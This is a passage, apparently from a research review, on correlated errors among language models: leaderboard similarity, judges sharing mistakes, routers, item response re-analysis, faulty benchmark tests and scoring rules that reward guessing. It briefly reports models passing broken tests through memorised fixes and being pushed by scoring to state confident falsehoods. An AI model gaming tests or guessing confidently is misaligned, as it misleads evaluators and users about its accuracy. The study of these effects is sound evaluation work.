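A CAPA of zero means two models agree no more than you would expect from their accuracy alone, and higher values mean their mistakes are more similar. If two models each assign 80% probability to the correct answer out of four options, their expected agreement, *c*_exp, is 0.80² + 0.20²/3 ≈ 0.653. If they agree 75% of the time, CAPA is about 0.28.

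Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks, and this also held within individual subjects. The result is not fully independent of Kim and colleagues' result, because both studies used the Hugging Face leaderboard. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant cause of the trend. However, CAPA's baseline does not account for differences in difficulty. The next section examines corrections for them.

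The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Many developers use preference data or reward models at this stage, so this is weak evidence that shared graders matter. These models may also have learned from the same example conversations, which could also explain the stronger trend.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to account for some wrong options being more tempting than others. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and, for each pair, used the answers of the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question's wrong options attract mistakes. Pairs still failed in the same way more often than this baseline predicted. But the baseline assumes that each model is equally likely to err on every question, so some of the excess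 may arise because some questions are harder than others.

Their main finding is that models whose writing shares more patterns also tend to fail on the same questions. They collected free-text replies to unrelated prompts and measured how much better two models' replies compress together than separately, a rough test for shared patterns in the text. After they corrected for the mix of characters used, the excess agreement in failures was about half as large for the least similar pairs as for the most similar. Differences in the meaning of the replies had almost no relation to shared failures. Models may therefore share habits that appear in both their prose and their exam mistakes, but this does not show where those habits came from.

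In multiple-choice tests, models can also agree because they favour the same letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that, apart from overall skill, letter preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models. When Ali rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letter. The pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably explains little of the agreement between large models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found in what Ding describes as an exploratory check that some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers on GPQA more often than chance would predict. Ding also found that part of one model's apparent confidence on GPQA came from the position of the options.

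These studies observe models only after training, so they cannot separate the possible causes of shared errors. Two models from one company may share training text, an older parent model, preference data and a reward model, and the company may have chosen both for their scores on the same benchmarks. The same-company effect of 6.6 points combines all of these factors. Agreement between models from different companies is no easier to interpret, because the companies can use the same public text, preference data and benchmarks. Leaderboards do not record which reward model a developer used, so a regression cannot include it. Even if they did, the regression might not isolate the reward model's effect, because developers who choose the same one may also make other similar choices.

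### When every model fails

Chen directly measured the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, because pairwise agreement does not determine it. The study used 67 models from 21 providers. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems with open answers, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted.

The observed rate is 5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. The hidden-score model, fitted to the average correlation between pairs, predicts 2.1%. Giving each of the 2,211 pairs its own correlation raises the prediction only to 2.3%. The observed rate is about 2.5 times the 2.1% prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. When Chen drew random groups of different sizes from the 67 models, the ratio of observed to predicted rates rose steadily from 1 for pairs to 2.5 for the full group, as a common shock would produce.

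| Benchmark | Models | All models wrong | 95% interval | Best single model | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | 3.0–8.1% | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 2.6–17.6% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0–3% | 84.6% | 100% |

Faulty marking could explain some of the common shock in mathematics. An earlier version of Chen's marking program misread wordy answers and got one model's accuracy wrong by 26 points. Chen also left out model variants built to reason at length, so other systems may be able to solve some of the 17 problems easily.

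Faulty marking is less likely to explain the programming result, because Chen kept a problem only if the test program accepted a solution already known to be correct. This left 63 of 140 problems, and the all-wrong rate was still about three times what the simple hidden-score model predicted, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.2. However, the estimate rests on five problems, and Chen had chosen difficult problems. On GPQA, at least one model answered each question correctly, but this was no longer true when Chen removed the answer options.

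These rates limit what a user can gain from a router. Even a perfect router fails on questions that every model gets wrong, so its advantage over the best single model is that model's error rate minus the share of questions that all the models get wrong. On MATH-500, that is 16.4% − 5.2%, or 11.2 percentage points.

Real routers captured almost none of the possible gain. Chen tested four on an easier mix of questions with 15 models, where the best model scored 92.3% and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%:

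- A router trained on word statistics captured 9% of the possible gain, with an interval so wide (−67% to 50%) that it may have captured none.
- A stronger statistical predictor of each model's success did slightly worse than always using the best model.
- A router trained to name the best model for each question did much worse.
- GPT-5-mini, given a summary of every model's strengths, sent every question to the best single model and so gained nothing.

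Chen's explanation is that a question's text contains little information about which model will be right when the leading models disagree. This matters more here than the all-wrong rate, since a perfect router would still have gained 4.4 points. Chen did not train routers on the 67-model data, so the table's last column shows only what is possible in principle.

Majority voting also did badly. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models and found that the majority vote was less accurate than the group's best member, by an average of 10 points on a hard benchmark and 2 points on the easier mix. Correlated errors were not the only reason, because two weaker models can also outvote a stronger one. When Chen used models of similar accuracy, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. On MATH-500, the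 advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors. These surely contribute, but differences in quality between the 15 models could also lower the vote's score below the best model's.

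### Judges that share the errors they should catch

To measure how shared mistakes distort a judge's marks, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for all the others. Shared wrong answers then earn undeserved credit, while right answers lose credit wherever the judge is wrong, so the error in the score is:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

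For example, suppose the judge is right on 85% of questions, the other model is right on 70%, and both are wrong on 10%. That leaves 5% of all questions where the model is right and the judge is wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both miss, the judge understates the model's accuracy by 1.7 points. At 60%, the HELM average, the judge overstates it by 1 point, and at 90%, by 4 points.

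In the leaderboard data, judges understated the accuracy of stronger models and inflated the scores of weaker ones, most when the weaker models came from the judge's own company or family. A judge that scores models by how often they agree with its own answers can never rank another model above itself, because it always agrees with itself.

In practice, AI judges usually read a reply and decide whether it is correct. Goel and colleagues had nine judges do this, without an answer key, for free-text answers from 39 models. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, though the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the smaller Qwen model).

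All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They do not claim to have shown causation, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. Their accuracy figures come from the multiple-choice versions, so the figures are an imperfect control for the quality of the free-text answers.

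Similarity also matters when one model labels training data for another. In 12 pairings of a small labelling model with a larger student, Goel and colleagues found that the student gained more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. The relationship was considerably weaker, but still present, after they controlled for the accuracy gap between the models.

Adding more judges helps less when they tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked judges which of two replies was better and compared their choices with the labels in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had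 a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

Using different providers made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. Combining both kinds raised the effective number of judges to 3.8, but the small models' independent votes were often wrong, and the majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

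Some of the correlation among the leading judges could come from wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which barely changed the correlation among the small judges. But the small judges disagree with the labels on more than a third of pairs, so a few extra wrong labels make little difference to their correlation. The leading judges disagree with the labels on only about 8% of pairs. If 4% of the labels were wrong and these judges otherwise erred independently, their correlation would be about 0.44. Nobody can tell from these data how many labels are wrong, and Hossain and colleagues say that their experiment does not identify the cause.

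*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* compares language-model judges with a cheaper kind of automatic judge. On a health benchmark, the language models repeated 44% of one cheaper judge's most confident errors, compared with the 25% expected from their general marking habits. On a set of student essays, the language models were stricter than the human markers, which explained most of the repeated errors. Two judges can therefore share mistakes because they misread the same answers or because both mark too strictly.

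### Résumés and forecasts

Kim and colleagues also looked at a task without an answer key. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10, and people rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations. Kim and colleagues subtracted the human rating from each model's rating. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Pairs of accurate models had higher correlations, and coming from the same company had no clear effect.

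Each model's error is measured against the same human rating, so a mistake in that rating looks like an error the models share, as a wrong answer in a benchmark's answer key would. If the human ratings were as noisy as each model's, the measured errors of two models with unrelated errors would still have a correlation of 0.5.

Kim and colleagues then used the ratings to simulate a job market. In one version, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would receive no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Kim and colleagues point out that some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, since all firms in a market advertised the same job.

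In another version, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, one per firm, so half would end up without work whatever the firms did. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because those who got one offer tended to get several. Applying widely also helped less. An applicant who applied to all 30 firms was about twice as likely to find work as one who applied to a single firm, compared with seven times when firms ranked people at random.

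Firms hired the best applicants when they used the newest model from each company, even though these models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly selected models. The newest models' greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity, a trade-off also described in the welfare theory of monoculture.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 settled questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The correlation of the models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. At face value, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some models may have seen the outcomes during training, but removing 154 suspect questions left the average correlation almost unchanged.

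These correlations overstate how similar the models' forecasts are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors. The human forecasts on Metaculus had a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. If the human figure roughly measures how unpredictable the events were, unpredictability alone would give the models' errors a correlation of about 0.5. The rest of the 0.77 correlation must then come from mistakes or missing information that the models share. One shared mistake is that all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

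Spiro then tested whether the models' biases had spread to human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Human forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but they also moved towards the true outcome. After controlling for the true outcome, Spiro detected no influence from the models.

This is weak evidence that no influence exists. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones recorded after 1 February 2023, which gave people little time to start relying on the new tool. And Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason than most people to defer to the models.

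Human and model biases were nevertheless similar on questions settled before ChatGPT's launch. Across five subject areas, from economics to technology, the models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes" in the same areas where people had earlier done so, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro infers that the models learned these biases from human writing. Five areas are too few to rule out chance, and the similarity disappeared in questions settled after the launch, although that change could also be due to chance. Even if the inference is right, shared graders could still contribute to the biases, because the people whose preferences train reward models may have the same biases as the people who wrote the text.

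## Re-analysis: telling shared measurement from the difficulty of the task

The leaderboard studies used baselines that treat every question as equally hard, so they counted agreement that comes from difficulty as excess. Jo and colleagues re-analysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, with 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face, using a baseline that includes difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Difficulty may have caused the excess, but a baseline that includes it can also remove agreement that has other causes, such as faults in the answer key.

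### Adding difficulty to the baseline

Item response theory is a method from educational testing that separates the ability of the people who sit an exam from the difficulty of its questions. Applied to AI, it gives each model an ability θ and each question two numbers, *a* and *d*. It then predicts:

P(correct) = Φ(*a*θ + *d*)

Here Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Easier questions have a higher *d*, and the discrimination *a* sets how much ability matters on a question. If *a* is 1, a model with ability 1 has a 98% chance of answering correctly on an easy question with *d* = 1 and a 31% chance on a hard one with *d* = −1.5. For a model with ability 0, the chances are 84% and 7%. If *a* were negative, the more able model would do worse.

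Under the null model, the AI models answer independently given these numbers. Both models in the example would then fail on the hard question about 65% of the time, simply because it is hard.

Jo and colleagues searched for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that made the recorded marks most probable. They then subtracted the predicted probability of a right answer from each mark (1 for right, 0 for wrong) to get a residual. A model that fails a question it had a 98% chance of answering correctly gets a residual of −0.98, while one that had a 31% chance gets −0.31. The excess correlation between two models is the correlation of their residuals over all questions. In the worked example with easy and hard questions, the errors of two unrelated systems had a correlation of 0.42. Subtracting the right prediction for each group of questions would reduce that to zero.

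They also gave every answer option its own difficulty, which turned HELM's 14,042 questions into 56,168 items. A model counts as succeeding on a wrong option if it doesn't choose it. The baseline can therefore account for tempting wrong options, which Kim and colleagues' random-pick baseline could not. The results changed little when they used whole questions instead.

The re-analysis compared four baselines: the two from the original studies, an item response model with the same difficulty for every question, and the full model. The first three left large positive correlations on both leaderboards, and only the full model reduced them. The last two differ only in whether difficulty varies between questions, so the reduction must come from the fitted difficulties, though these may not measure how hard the questions are.

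### What the fitted difficulty can contain

The item response model infers each question's difficulty from the failures of the same models under study. It sets the difficulty so that the predicted number of correct answers is close to the actual number, so the residuals on any one question nearly cancel out across the models. If they cancel exactly, the average correlation between pairs of models must be about −1/(*m*−1) for *m* models, or −0.014 for the 72 on HELM.

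This is true whether the models are unrelated or nearly identical. A slightly negative correlation is therefore not evidence that models avoid one another's mistakes. Excess correlation can appear only when some models fail together on questions that others answer, so a failure common to every model cannot produce it.

Suppose ten copies of one model all answer the same 70% of questions correctly and miss the rest. A fit to these ten alone can match their results perfectly by treating 70% of the questions as extremely easy and 30% as extremely hard, which leaves no residuals and no sign that the ten are the same. If we add 90 unrelated models that each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, about 63 of the 100 models succeed on a question that the copies missed. The question then no longer looks very hard, and the copies' joint failure shows up in the residuals.

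Jo and colleagues found this effect in real data. When they fitted the model to only OpenAI's systems on HELM, those systems seemed uncorrelated, and the fitted difficulties clustered at the extremes. As they added other companies' systems, the difficulties spread out and the estimated correlation among OpenAI's systems rose.

They repeated the exercise with models they trained themselves to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The models were 40 random forests (a method that averages many decision trees), 15 small neural networks and 2 logistic regressions. The random forests looked independent when analysed alone, but their correlation became visible as they added other kinds of model to the analysis, ending with 25 artificial models for which every case was equally hard. They conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure where it is strongest. They also prove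 that the estimates become more stable as the models and questions become more varied.

A richer null model can also remove uneven agreement. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some null model makes the systems look independent. For example, if two systems always succeed or fail together, a null model can label each question "both right" or "both wrong" and treat the label as a property of the question. Given the label, each system's result is certain, so the results are statistically independent. For *m* systems, 2ᵐ labels are always enough, which is 1,024 for ten systems.

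Such labels restate the results without explaining them, and researchers can easily build less extreme versions by accident. Item response models can give each model several abilities instead of one, and each question a separate discrimination for each ability. As Jo and colleagues raised the number of abilities from 1 to 64, the remaining correlations fell towards zero on both leaderboards. With 64 abilities for 72 models on HELM, the null model has almost one dimension per model. Jo and colleagues advise researchers to choose null models from a theory of how the data arose, try several reasonable ones, and look for an explanation if the answers differ.

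The re-analysis cannot separate a hard question from a badly marked one. If the answer key is wrong and every model loses the mark, the fit treats the question as very hard and the correct option as a very tempting mistake. It therefore removes the effect of wrong keys from the excess correlation, along with the effect of real difficulty. The re-analysis can still show whether some models agree with one another more than the fit predicts.

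An estimate of difficulty from outside the models would avoid the circularity, but human ratings cannot readily replace fitted difficulties. *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, fitted difficulties to the answers of 35 models and found a rank correlation of only 0.34 with people's ratings of the same problems, or 0.28 with Qwen models alone. Human ratings are imprecise, and a problem that tires a person may be routine for a model, so a low correlation does not mean that the fitted difficulties are wrong. It does mean that difficulty for these models should not be treated as a measure of difficulty in general.

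### Clusters that follow the maker

Jo and colleagues then estimated two abilities for each model. On HELM, the estimates fell along a single line that closely followed overall accuracy. One ability is therefore enough to describe these models, but we can't tell from the data whether the models are independent or too similar for their common habits to show.

The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that had little to do with accuracy. The clusters appeared to reflect the models' origins, including common contributors, model families and development pipelines. An analysis of accuracy by type of question did not support the idea that the clusters specialised in different subjects, such as mathematics and reading. Jo and colleagues take the clusters as evidence of real monoculture, because difficulty and subject do not explain them.

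A second dimension alone would have been weaker evidence. Ali simulated models that differed in only one skill and still found an apparent second factor, larger than noise would normally produce, because right-or-wrong marks correlate more strongly between questions of similar difficulty. But there is no obvious reason why that artefact would sort models by maker, or why a wrong answer key would, since every model on the leaderboard was marked against the same key. That leaves the same mix of common ancestry, data and graders that explains the same-company effect in the leaderboard data.

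Ali's own data also suggest that the extra correlation comes from closely related models. The 24 models answered 500 questions four times each, with the options reordered each time, and Ali counted a question as right only if a model got it right all four times. A model guessing with a fixed preference among letters would manage that at most once in 256 tries. After Ali accounted for a single skill, only a marginal excess of correlation remained. It vanished when Ali kept one model from each group of successive releases or close variants, whichever model that was, but survived every time Ali removed the same number of other models at random. The test would usually have detected a second skill as strong as the first, but would have detected one half as strong only about one time in five, so it could have missed weaker connections between unrelated makers.

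### The same questions in two formats

If models fail together more or less often when the same questions are asked or marked differently, difficulty alone cannot explain it. Chen made this comparison with 130 questions from the science benchmark GPQA. When the questions had four options, there were none that all 52 models failed. Chen then removed the options and asked for free answers. Eighteen models gave usable answers to 79 of the questions, and all eighteen failed ten of them, or 12.7% (95% interval 6.2% to 22.0%). Chen concludes that models fail together because a task is open-ended, not because of its subject.

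Guessing weakens the comparison. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, all of them would miss a question about once in three million times. Even if a tempting wrong option left each model only a 10% chance of guessing correctly, all 52 would miss it just 0.4% of the time. So even when no model knows the answer, a group this large will almost never all miss a four-option question unless their wrong choices are strongly correlated. Correct guesses are less likely with the ten options of MMLU-Pro, where Bradley did find questions that every model missed.

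Accuracy gives a rough idea of how much guessing matters. For the eleven models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% with options to 51% without. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, a score of 66% means it knows about 55% of the answers and gets the other 11 points by luck. Losing those lucky guesses would explain 11 points of the 15-point drop. The best score fell from 91% to 77%, but guessing would explain only 3 of those 14 points. Something else must have lowered the strongest models' scores. They may have used the options to check their calculations, or free answers may have been marked more strictly.

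The group of models also shrank between the two versions, from 52 to 18. The models in a smaller group are more likely to all be wrong, and Chen gives matched figures for accuracy but not for the all-wrong rate.

The grader changed too. A program had compared letters in the first version, whereas five language models judged the free answers against a reference answer. The majority decided, no judge marked its own answers, and a tie counted as wrong. Chen also applied two other rules to the same verdicts:

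| An answer counts as correct if | Questions all 18 models failed | Share of 79 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one judge accepts it | 3 | 3.8% |
| most judges accept it | 10 | 12.7% |
| every judge accepts it | 19 | 24.1% |

The all-wrong rate thus changes more than sixfold even though the questions, models and answers stay the same. Chen correctly emphasises that the rate stays above zero under every rule, but three questions are a weak basis for a conclusion.

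Each pair of judges agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.73 and 0.92 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But judges also agree when they make the same mistake. For example, kappa rises if all five reject a correct answer because its wording differs from the reference. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading judges are correlated.

Removing the options also exposes faults in the questions. When a reference answer is wrong, at least one of 52 models will probably pick it from a list by mistake, but few will arrive at it without the options. Options also specify details that the question leaves out, such as the unit in the kilojoule question that Liu described.

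Some of the ten joint failures are probably real, since graduate-level science questions are hard without multiple-choice options. A few specialists could quickly find out how many by reading all 180 answers, eighteen for each question.

### Wrong keys and faulty tests

Some benchmarks have been read that way. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark with 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software. A model must change the code to address each one, and its change counts as correct if it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

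They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task was to write a program that reads type hints in Python code, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. That name wasn't in the description, so a model that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests covered three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

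These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Faulty tests could therefore have caused most of the failures that leading models still shared.

The actual failures were less consistent, because some models passed tests that they should not have been able to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. The models' training data contained some of the benchmark's source material. A faulty grader can thus make systems that work only from the description fail together and systems that have seen the original fix succeed together.

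The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it could find overly strict tests but was unlikely to find overly lenient ones. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for both in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark the company had recommended as a replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and 200 were found to be broken. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

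Some of the broken tasks had tests that let incomplete solutions pass. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of them, because the sound tasks make up only 70% of the benchmark. Lenient tests and memory of the original code are both likely reasons. An audit of failures alone would miss these cases and underestimate how often systems go wrong together.

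The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues comes closer to an experiment, because on one benchmark they changed the questions and answers but kept the same language-model judge. CMT-Benchmark contains 50 problems in condensed matter theory. Physicists reviewed all of them, whether or not models had failed them, then repaired 29 and dropped one. The scores of six models from six developers rose by 16 to 32 points, so faults in the benchmark had been lowering all six models' scores. The repairs often supplied a missing assumption, which could also have made some problems a little easier, although the physicists tried to avoid that.

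Ansari and colleagues first changed the grader on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics. They had no access to the official answers, so physicists derived their own for 56 of the 70 problems. GPT-5.6-Sol's official score on all 70 was 32.3%. It scored 82.6% on the 56 with their original wording, and 87.5% after the physicists had repaired or dropped some questions. Nearly all of the rise therefore came before the physicists changed any questions. The new grading may not explain the whole rise, though, because the second evaluation also covered fewer problems and ran the model in a coding agent with tools.

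The share of models' errors caused by bad labels or questions varies widely between benchmarks. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* reports shares from 0% to 93%, and the share is above half on most of the older benchmarks. A correction measured on one benchmark therefore can't be applied to another.

Experts are expensive, but the pattern of marks can be used to choose which questions they check. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* starts from the common practice of summarising a model by its total score. If the total captures everything the marks reveal about ability, more able models must have a better chance on every question, and success on any question should correlate with a high total. An error in the answer key often reverses this correlation, because strong models lose the mark for giving the correct answer, while weak models sometimes happen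 to give the wrong answer listed in the key. On the nine benchmarks in the study, reviewers confirmed faults in up to 84% of the questions that the method flagged. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, removing faulty questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second-highest.

However, this method works only on questions that some models get right and others get wrong. When every model misses a question, the marks do not vary, so they cannot be correlated with anything. The method therefore cannot flag the questions that matter most for the all-wrong rate.

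Shared errors can also remain after questions with suspect reference answers are removed. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 openly available models to estimate quantities that nobody would know exactly, and measured each error in powers of ten. They averaged each model's error over about 350 attempts at each of 529 questions, to remove chance variation between attempts. These average errors correlated at between 0.6 and 0.7 across models, even after a correction for the models' shared tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the average error per question by only about 5%, so wrong reference answers were not the main cause.

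Such numerical answers show the direction of the error, which right-or-wrong marks do not. A hard question should make unrelated estimators miss by more, but some would miss high and others low. These models missed in the same direction, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the errors. Something must have biased the models the same way, which could be common training text or a feature of the questions, such as a surprisingly large quantity. Fortuna and Bertalanič leave the cause open.

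### A test that would separate the causes

Leaderboard scores reflect the combined effects of training, questions and marking, and no null model can separate these effects afterwards. To separate them, an experiment would have to change one factor at a time.

The easiest comparison keeps the questions and the models' answers and changes only the grader. Researchers could mark one stored set of answers with the original key, with a key that experts have corrected, and with human readers who have never seen the key. Joint failures that disappear under a different grader came from the marking, and those that remain are in the answers. This works only if the graders make different errors, so five language models that share one reference answer are a poor choice. The graders also need to re-mark the answers that were first marked correct. On four of their six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues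 examined only failures, so their corrections could raise a score but never lower it.

A second comparison keeps the grader and changes the task. Problems generated by a computer program suit this well because the experimenter can set the number of steps in each calculation and the correct answer is certain, so harder problems can't introduce grading errors. The experimenter then sets difficulty through the problem's design rather than estimating it from the models' failures, which removes the circularity in the item response model. If joint failures rise with the number of steps by as much as each model's own failure rate predicts, difficulty is a sufficient explanation. If models also give the same wrong answer when many different errors were possible, they must share a tendency to make that error. Rewording each problem would show whether that tendency depends on how the question is phrased.

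Neither comparison can detect the effect of a grader that has already shaped the models. Detecting it requires changing the training signal while keeping the base model the same. Researchers would take several copies of one base model and train half against reward model A and half against reward model B, using a different random seed for each run. They would then compare how strongly errors correlate between two copies trained with the same reward model and between two trained with different ones. All the copies have the same ancestry and face the same questions and answer key, so these influences contribute to both correlations. If the correlation were 0.6 for copies with the same reward model and 0.5 for the others, the shared reward model would account for the difference of 0.1, and everything else for the remaining 0.5.

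The two groups must end up about equally accurate, because correlation depends on accuracy. The two reward models must have different blind spots, or the measured difference will be too small. Neither A nor B can grade the final answers, because a model trained against A will tend to get high scores from A exactly where A is wrong. Adding a second base model would show whether the effect also appears between systems built on different base models, as those of competing companies are.

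## The record of benchmarks used as targets

Such an experiment would be expensive, but developers have already spent years trying to score well on the same tests, and many of their results are public. If this makes systems alike, they should share the behaviours that the scoring rewards, or show gains together on the tests that disappear on new data.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. They argue that this helps explain why language models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods, after training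 that often aims to prevent it.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and subtracting *t*/(1−*t*) points for each wrong answer. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average:

*p* − (1−*p*) × *t*/(1−*t*) = (*p*−*t*)/(1−*t*)

Abstaining earns zero, so answering raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that would put the break-even point at two thirds.) Ordinary scoring corresponds to *t* = 0.

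To see how much the rule matters, suppose two models know the answers to the same 70% of questions. On the other 30%, one abstains and the other guesses, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 70% | 0% | 30% | 70 | 70 |
| Always guesses | 76% | 24% | 0% | 76 | 4 |

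A developer who picks models by ordinary benchmark score will keep one that guesses over one that abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair reply that contains made-up facts. Four of the ten use a language model as a grader, which may sometimes accept a wrong guess as correct.

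Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few hallucination tests will not be enough while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They want those benchmarks to state, in each question's instructions, how confident a model should be before it answers. A model given this threshold can adjust to it, so one model may be the best at every threshold. If the penalty for wrong answers is unstated, developers have to choose between more right answers and fewer wrong ones without knowing which will score higher.

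Kalai and colleagues' argument is about incentives, and they did not retrain any model under a different scoring rule. They reproduce measurements from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its success rate before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. That fits the argument, though reinforcement learning changed much about GPT-4 besides its test scores.

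Models that all guess when unsure can be wrong on the same questions without giving the same wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities are well calibrated after its first training on text, its error rate on arbitrary facts will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should be wrong on at least about a fifth of birthday questions. Models trained on much the same web pages will therefore tend to lack the same facts. But when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one researcher's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Models from three companies gave three different wrong titles for the same researcher's dissertation. Models are more likely to agree on a wrong answer when a question offers a short list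 of options and one wrong option is tempting.

### How often leading models guess

If right-or-wrong scoring encouraged guessing equally among all developers, their leading models should guess about equally often. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, built the AA-Omniscience benchmark because it was also concerned that tests without a penalty for errors encourage models and their developers to attempt every question. The benchmark covers facts from business, law, health, software and other fields. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one and abstaining scores zero, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. A model that never abstains or gives a partial answer has a rate of 100%.

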